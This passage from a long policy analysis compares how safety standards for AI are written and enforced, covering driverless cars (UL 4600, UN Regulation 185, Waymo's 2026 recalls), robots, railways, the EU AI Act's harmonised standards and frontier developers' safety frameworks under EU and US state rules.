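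A developer would also have to justify training choices, explaining why a particular type of network suits the task and what protects the car when the network is wrong. These reasons, the data checks and the test results become evidence in a structured argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes making this argument as an activity that spans the system's entire life. DO-178C has no such argument, so the car industry's document is more advanced in this respect. It also came out at least two years before the aviation committee's standard, although developers do not have to satisfy a regulator with the result.

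### UL 4600 asks for an argument

UL 4600 comes from UL, a US safety organisation that began by testing electrical goods for insurers. Koopman, of Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting, and the first edition appeared in April 2020. It requires the developer of a driverless vehicle to write a safety case, also called an assurance case. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes the case as covering the infrastructure and the company's processes as well as the vehicle.

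UL 4600 lists many things that a developer may have forgotten, such as unusual road users, worn sensors or poor maintenance. The developer has to address each item in the safety case or explain why it doesn't apply, and somebody independent of the project assesses the result. The standard doesn't prescribe techniques or set a pass mark for road tests. Each company has to argue that its system is safe, whereas the railway tables favour techniques they already list.

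For the emergency brake, the developer might claim that the car brakes without cause too rarely to endanger the traffic behind it. An assessor would ask how often would be too often, where the test roads were and whether they had bridges. The weakness is that the developer proposes the limit on needless braking, an arrangement that Khlaaf and West object to. UL 4600's lists make it harder to overlook a hazard, but a company can still choose a lenient limit.

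ISO followed in 2025 with ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for level 3 and 4 systems. Its scope, as reproduced in BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, exempts any system that was in operation or under development before publication. The specification therefore doesn't apply to the driverless taxis that were already on the road. ISO 26262 has a similar exemption, and years of design work are hard to redo.

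### Koopman's complaint and the industry's reply

Koopman has complained for years that companies developing driverless cars won't commit to the standards their own industry wrote. He also criticizes companies that say they follow the "spirit" of a standard. That claim is hard to check because an assessor can only compare a company's work with the standard's text.

Developers reply that existing standards are poorly suited to driverless cars, that fixed rules would slow innovation, and that they already use the useful parts of those standards. In 2020, for example, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, said its safety methods drew on ISO 26262 and other standards but did not strictly follow them.

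The reply was reasonable at the time. ISO 26262 rates how well a driver can control a malfunctioning car, which makes little sense without a driver, and the 2019 version of ISO 21448 was meant for driver assistance. The reply has become less convincing since, because a standard that prescribes no techniques, like UL 4600, can hardly block new ones. Companies may also worry, though they are less likely to say so, that a public commitment would help an injured person's lawyers show where the company fell short.

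Koopman is the main author of one of the standards and has an interest in seeing it used, but his complaint shows a problem with the idea that rules should grow from within a field. The car industry's experts agreed on several documents in about five years, faster than aviation's experts did, yet some of the companies with the most advanced products still didn't feel bound by them. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA backed DO-178 from its first year.

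### The United Nations rules of 2026

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum passed the same requirements in two forms because countries belong to two different treaties on vehicle rules.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
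|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
| Vote | More than half of the 62 parties took part, and all voted in favour | 13 countries voted in favour, including the United States, Canada and China |
| Effect | One country's approval is valid in the others that apply the regulation | Each country decides how to put the rules into its own law |

A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. They apply to cars that do all the driving themselves, not to driver assistance systems.

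The rules centre on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that the manufacturer must argue from evidence that the car is free of unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system with regular audits, combine simulation with track and road tests, and show that its simulations are credible. Once the cars are in service, it must investigate safety incidents and report them to the authorities.

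The performance requirements are qualitative; for example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* states that the car must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

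The UN has in effect given legal force to UL 4600's approach, the safety case, which is much older than either UL 4600 or the UN's rules. This resembles aviation's mixed model, except that each manufacturer proposes its own evidence and an official must decide whether an argument about a neural network is good enough. China seems to have wanted more certainty. Its representative said China's national regulation would add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

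Problems of interpretation appeared within months. In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 lacked instructions for assessing them, and that some of the instructions didn't correspond to any requirement. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a new workshop of governments and industry bodies met the next month to discuss how to apply the text. Aviation authorities had similar problems interpreting DO-178B.

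Machine learning itself is still on the agenda, and Japan has asked for work on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding what the car does. Japan is concerned that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's decisions or find the cause of an accident. End-to-end systems also undermine the method of dividing a risk limit among components, because they have no separate component, such as a pedestrian detector, to set a target for.

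The Netherlands has proposed that authorities audit how a company manages its AI, including its data, training and model updates. The proposal refers to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and the general AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, so it would bring consensus standards closer to UN law. Companies would also not need a new approval each time they update a model. However, any retrained network can make new mistakes, and an audit of the company's procedures wouldn't necessarily find them.

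### Self-certification and recall in the United States

The United States voted for the UN rules, but the vote doesn't change US law. Sidley's lawyers think the country will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, but a safety case is an argument that an official has to judge. US manufacturers also certify their own vehicles. The National Academies observe that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) usually becomes involved near the end of development, whereas the FAA takes part from early on.

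Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the federal government was developing safety requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. NHTSA also began to update its voluntary guidance that year, with possible chapters on safety cases and road works, and gave the public until July 2027 to comment.

#### Waymo in November 2026

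On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 in California, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every city, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

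On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. They appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

| Recall | What happened | Remedy by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes | Eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries | None yet; the cars stayed off freeways |
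| Police directing traffic by hand | A collision after a car followed an officer's directions and something then blocked the officer from view | A software update, completed on 6 November |

A software update does not always fix the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA was also investigating why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. Most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had installed a remedy.

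ISO 21448 seems to apply to the lane closures, since there is no sign that any sensor or computer broke down. Waymo called the circumstances unusual, but road works are an obvious example of conditions that might confuse a driverless car. After the first incidents in October, they were also a known hazardous scenario. The standard allows developers to narrow the operational design domain until they have a better remedy, and keeping the cars off freeways does that. Waymo took that step nationally only after California had banned its cars from freeways there.

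Waymo's overall record is nevertheless good. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) reports the company's September 2026 statement that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the distance as 271 million miles and advises some caution about the method.

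A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The 82% figure is consistent with the freeway ban because it counts only crashes that caused injuries. The eleven cars that drove in closed lanes hurt nobody, so they aren't included, but any of them could have hit a road worker. Waymo's cars had also driven too few miles to show much about the risk of deaths. At the US rate of a little over one road death per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected over that distance.

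No consensus standard played a visible part in the ban or the recalls, though Waymo's engineers may well have used ideas from ISO 21448 or UL 4600. California acted on its finding that the cars were a hazard, and a recall in the United States depends on whether a vehicle has a safety defect, so neither authority needed a standard to act.

This evidence does not fully support either side of the argument about who should write the rules. A company that was not required to follow a standard seems to have built cars that injure far fewer people than human drivers do. But the public discovered the trouble with closed freeway lanes, and a regulator with the power to withdraw permission ended it. If an outsider had reviewed a safety case beforehand, they might have asked about road works, although no such review would have caught everything.

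### A classification for every industry

Makers of robots, lifts and factory controls face similar questions, and most of them work under IEC 61508 or a standard derived from it. In January 2024 ISO and IEC published a technical report for them, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It classifies AI by what the AI does and by how well engineers can check it. The examples in the table are for a factory robot arm.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
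|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions in it | A network stops the arm when it sees a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A network warns that a safety sensor is getting dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that makes decisions | An AI tool writes the code that stops the arm |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no such decisions | An AI tool suggests extra tests |
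| C | Outside the safety system, but can affect it indirectly | A network moves the arm, and so affects how often it has to stop |
| D | Outside the safety system and kept separate from it | A network sorts the finished parts |

The other scale has three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology under the existing safety standards. Those standards aren't enough for class II, but engineers can name the properties the technology needs and have methods for showing that it has them. No adequate set of methods is known for class III. A small model might be in class I if an engineer can read all of its rules, while many neural networks are candidates for class II.

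The usage levels help designers find a way around the problem. If a conventional light curtain cuts the power whenever someone reaches towards the arm, the network that moves the arm drops from A1 to C. The classes depend on the state of research. If researchers found a way to verify a class III network, it could move to class II without being changed, so machine learning research directly affects what the safety engineers' rules allow.

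TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements to comply with. ISO and IEC are turning it into a technical specification, TS 22440, with three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. The committees were still drafting it in 2025. AI specialists and the people responsible for IEC 61508 are writing it together. This arrangement is closer to what the Toulouse group had in mind than a committee from a single industry would be.

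### Why trains have moved more slowly

EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 as the European railway software standard in 2023, with little change for AI. The new standard also took over the rules for software on board trains, and it gives developers more freedom to work iteratively, which suits machine learning because it involves retraining. But it kept EN 50128's grades for AI, so a supplier who wants to use a neural network to detect people on the track still has to convince an assessor to accept it.

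The German project safe.trAIn, which Siemens led from 2022 to 2024 with government funding, tried to work out what would make a convincing safety case for using machine learning to run a regional train without a driver on ordinary track. Its members included railway suppliers, research institutes and inspection companies.

They worked on a safety case for the network that detects obstacles. One method starts from a list of known weaknesses of machine learning, such as unrepresentative data or answers that change when the image changes slightly. For each weakness, the engineers set a measurable requirement, then collect evidence that the weakness is absent or small enough to accept. This gives the assessor something specific to check for each weakness. However, the list can include only weaknesses that researchers have already discovered. The project produced methods and a demonstration, but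 not an approved train.

Railways also have limited need for machine learning. Driverless metros have run since the 1980s without it, because fences and platform doors keep people off the track and the signalling system keeps trains apart. Trains need a neural network only on open lines, where it has to watch the track in place of the driver.

That job is harder on a train than in a car. A car at 50 km/h can stop in about 12 metres once the brakes are fully on. A train at 160 km/h that slows by one metre per second every second needs almost a kilometre to stop. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall is between three and four pixels high in the image from a camera with 1,080 rows of pixels and a 30-degree vertical view. A longer lens would enlarge the person but could lose sight of the track on a bend. There are also far more public images of roads than of track seen from the front of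 a train.

European law offers three grounds for accepting a new risk. The most promising here is comparison with a reference system, which would be the human driver. A driver often can't stop in time either, so a network might not have to be very good to match one. But the railway would first have to measure how far ahead drivers notice people in rain, in darkness and after several hours at work. The assessor would then have to decide whether matching drivers on average is enough, since a network may miss a person in plain daylight whom any driver would have seen.

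## 2021 to 2026: general AI laws and the standards beneath them

A railway assessor can reject a neural network that monitors the track, but no equivalent assessor examines a program that ranks job applicants. In 2021 the European Commission proposed a law to cover AI in nearly every industry, and several American states have since passed narrower ones. These laws need technical detail as much as aviation rules do. For high-risk uses, the EU relies on standards committees to supply it. For the most powerful models, legislators have largely built on practices that the developers wrote themselves.

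### How the AI Act works with standards

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk either because of its use, such as hiring, policing or running critical infrastructure, or because it is a safety component in a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift.

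The act describes what these systems must achieve only in general terms. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative", and a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that makes a program for ranking job applicants can't tell from these words which groups of applicants to test the program on or how many errors are too many.

Provisions of this kind are known as essential requirements. Since 1985, EU product laws have often left the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions:

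1. The Commission asks the standards bodies, in this case CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC, for standards on particular articles of the law.
2. A committee of experts drafts them. Commission officials attend as observers, without drafting or voting.
3. The Commission checks each finished standard against the law and its own request.
4. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

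A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat its product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may use another method but has to prove it is good enough, much like an applicant who departs from DO-178C. The European Ombudsman wrote in 2025 that harmonised standards can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance.

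Following a standard can also spare a company an outside inspection. The maker of a hiring program assesses its own product whether or not it follows a standard. The maker of a facial identification system may assess its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards or similar specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a government. If the standard has a gap, the product might go on sale without anyone outside the company having checked it.

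### The separate route for aircraft, cars and trains

Almost none of the AI Act applies directly to aircraft, cars and trains. When the Commission writes detailed rules under the safety laws for these products, it must take the act's high-risk requirements "into account". EASA's proposed rules of November 2025 are an early result. The developer of a runway detector therefore doesn't have to satisfy the AI Act and EASA separately, but EASA will ask for much of what the act requires, such as representative data, adapted to aircraft.

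This arrangement respects the older industries' expertise. The National Academies consider it essential to harmonise cross-industry AI standards with each industry's own safety standards. But "take into account" is a weaker instruction than "apply", and the act sets no deadline for the aviation, car and rail rules.

In July 2026 the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The amendment moved machinery to the same sectoral route as aviation, so the requirements for a neural network that stops a factory robot will come from machinery law. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, whereas aviation has no deadline. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the ones for the AI Act and get the same presumption of conformity.

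The amendment also lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in aircraft, cars and trains before those industries have finished their rules. A state that does so must first write a framework for the tests and notify the Commission. This could especially help railways, because they have few images of people on the track and need trials on real lines to collect more.

### JTC 21 and the missing standards

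CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write AI standards. The Commission first formally requested the standards in 2023, before the act was final, and set a deadline of the end of April 2025, which JTC 21 missed.

About a dozen Commission officials had reviewed all the drafts against a checklist in February 2025. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. The reviewers found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission also judged an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation, unsuitable because it uses "risk" in a different sense from the act. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas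 the act is concerned with harm to other people.

In October 2025 the standards bodies took emergency measures, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They told JTC 21 to form a small group of its active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and set a new target of the last quarter of 2026. If the public consultation on a draft had a positive outcome, they would skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next edition.

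Leaving the comments until later weakens consensus, which is supposed to include reconciling conflicting arguments. Suppose a trade union points out during the consultation that a test for hiring programs ignores older applicants. If enough national bodies still approve the draft, the standard could be published with that fault, and companies could rely on it until the committee wrote a new edition. National bodies can still reject a draft at the consultation stage, so a weaker safeguard remains.

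The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and the European consumer organisation ANEC had contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. On 19 October the Commission announced that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). EN 18286 seems to be the only standard so far that gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

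EN 18286 covers how a company governs, documents and controls its work. A company can have an excellent quality system and still not know how accurate its hiring program has to be, so it is hard to accept the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything". A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 under development. The published ones include competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, while those on risk management and trustworthiness, which are closer to the question of accuracy, are still drafts.

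#### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The EU gave the late standards as one of its main reasons, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

| Date | What applies under the amended act |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
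| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, and the Commission's power to fine those developers |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if JTC 21 is late again. But many products will be exempt for years. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring program to a private employer on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to release products just before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would improve the products.

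In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a delay doesn't answer that objection. The delay does help with the narrower problem of missing standards, but the same regulation adds to the committees' work by requiring the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI Act with the laws for particular products.

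### Political choices in technical committees

Soon after the Commission proposed the act, the law scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making. These bodies are private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights. Companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings, but most groups that represent the public cannot, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards.

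Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for engineering jobs, and 400 of the men and 200 of the women are qualified. A hiring program that shortlists 80% of the qualified people in each group, and no one else, picks 320 men and 160 women. Qualified men and women have the same chance of being shortlisted, but men overall are twice as likely to be picked as women. To shortlist 240 of each, the program would have to include at least 40 unqualified women and turn away at least 160 qualified men. A standard that tests for fairness has to favour one of these outcomes or let the company choose. More technical skill won't settle which is right, because people disagree about what fairness requires.

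The usual defence is that legislators can't write test methods. A parliament can't determine how many CVs a tester needs or how to check the labels, and a number written into law could be out of date before the law applied. The Commission adds that standards work needs industry expertise. It rejected a proposal to apply its own conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21 because those rules would exclude any expert whose company provides AI systems.

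This defence is convincing for methods but not for choices like the one between the two shortlists. Before any committee wrote about aviation software, the FAA had decided how rare a catastrophic failure must be. The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but doesn't say how much that is. So although the EU appears to follow the mixed model, with public goals and consensus methods, the goal is too vague to constrain the committee much. The Commission could write "common specifications" itself, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

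#### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that, according to a survey of JTC 21's working groups, more than half of the members were academics, independent experts, or people from civil society or public authorities.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the bodies' code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about each other's affiliations. An "independent" expert could also be a consultant with industry clients, so the campaigners want consultants to name their clients. RTCA, by contrast, printed its committee's membership list in DO-178B.

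JTC 21 gives the public more of a voice than the DO-178B committee did, which had no passenger group. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk management and quality management, trade unions lead the one on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU pays for some of this, giving ANEC about €1.37 million a year for its standards work in all fields and the trade unions' confederation €366,000.

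The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. EU courts have held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and since a 2024 judgment the public has had a right to see them once the Commission has cited them. The public has no similar right to the minutes, so people may not be able to find out who argued for a standard.

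### Developers wrote their own frameworks first

General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, are even harder to fit into a standard because they have no single task. Their developers started writing safety rules before any law required them to. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish such documents.

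The frameworks work in broadly the same way. A developer lists abilities that could make a model very dangerous, such as helping a novice produce a biological weapon. It sets a threshold for each ability, tests its models, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. For example, the developer might have to protect the model better against theft and block dangerous questions before releasing it.

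The AI companies' safety frameworks are the clearest case of endogenous practice in the history of these standards. People who build the models designed the thresholds and tests, whereas the Toulouse group came mostly from industries that wanted to use machine learning. The frameworks appeared quickly and dealt with dangers that no committee had covered. But each company wrote its own, so competitors had no chance to object, and each can change its rules. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, while an aircraft maker can't relax its DO-178C objectives because a competitor is less careful.

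#### The EU code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. Developers who choose to sign it must write a safety framework, test their models, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties.

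Developers can rely on the code to show that they meet their obligations, but it gives no presumption of conformity, so it has less legal force than a harmonised standard. It also leaves each developer to define which risks are acceptable, so Khlaaf and West's objection to developers setting their own safety thresholds applies too.

Parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI come from older industries. One commitment requires a developer to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) relates this requirement to best practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist for applying it. The guide appeared 15 months after the code, much as regulators had to explain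 DO-178B after its publication.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to publish their own frameworks and follow them. Each framework must describe how the developer approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but the law does not require compliance with any particular standard.

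The law doesn't define "industry-consensus", and the phrase can mean much less than "consensus" does at ISO or in American federal policy. Four leading developers who agreed on a testing method could plausibly call it an industry consensus, even if no user or independent scientist had taken part.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; California allows 15 days. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue, so developers may worry more about the publicity than the fine.

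Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. How useful these audits are will depend on the standard the auditors use. If they use the developer's own framework, they can determine whether the developer followed it, but not whether it was enough to keep people safe.

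#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

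The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. They also choose and pay the auditors, which has some of the same weaknesses as Boeing's control over the engineers who approved its work for the FAA, although the FAA at least had the legal power to withhold the certificate.

| Rules | Who writes the technical content | Who checks it | What can happen on failure |
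|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | JTC 21 | Usually the company itself; a notified body for some products | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal from sale |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, then each developer in its framework | The AI Office | The same fines under the act; restriction or recall of the model |
| State laws | Each developer in its framework | State officials; in Illinois also an independent auditor from 2028 | Fines, up to $1 million for a first violation in New York |
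| White House accord | Each company, subject to the coming minimum standards | Auditors that the company hires | No legal penalty under a voluntary commitment |

### How the new rules compare with the older standards

Aviation was able to improve DO-178 and the rules around it partly because investigators published what went wrong. The new AI laws have started to create separate records of AI failures. If a developer lost control of a model and someone died, the developer would have to report it to New York within 72 hours, to the AI Office within 10 days under the EU code, and to California within 15 days, or sooner in California if more lives were in immediate danger. California will publish only anonymous summaries, once a year. None of these laws creates an independent body to investigate incidents and publish their causes, so an engineer at a rival company may never learn enough to avoid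 the same mistake.

AI regulators also have less power before release than the FAA, which can keep an aircraft on the ground by refusing it a type certificate. No American state law in this group requires approval before a developer releases a model. The AI Office can restrict or recall a general-purpose model, but normally only once it is on the market. The National Academies have proposed something closer to advance approval for machine learning in safety-critical systems. Review boards, like those for medical experiments on people, would examine the plans before a trial and again as the trial developed.

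The widest gap is in measuring how bad a failure would be. Aircraft makers all use the FAA's severity classes and probability limits. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines "severe" harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under California's definition but fall below OpenAI's threshold. Neither document sets a maximum acceptable probability for such an event, so an auditor can't calculate whether a model is safe enough, even with perfect test results.
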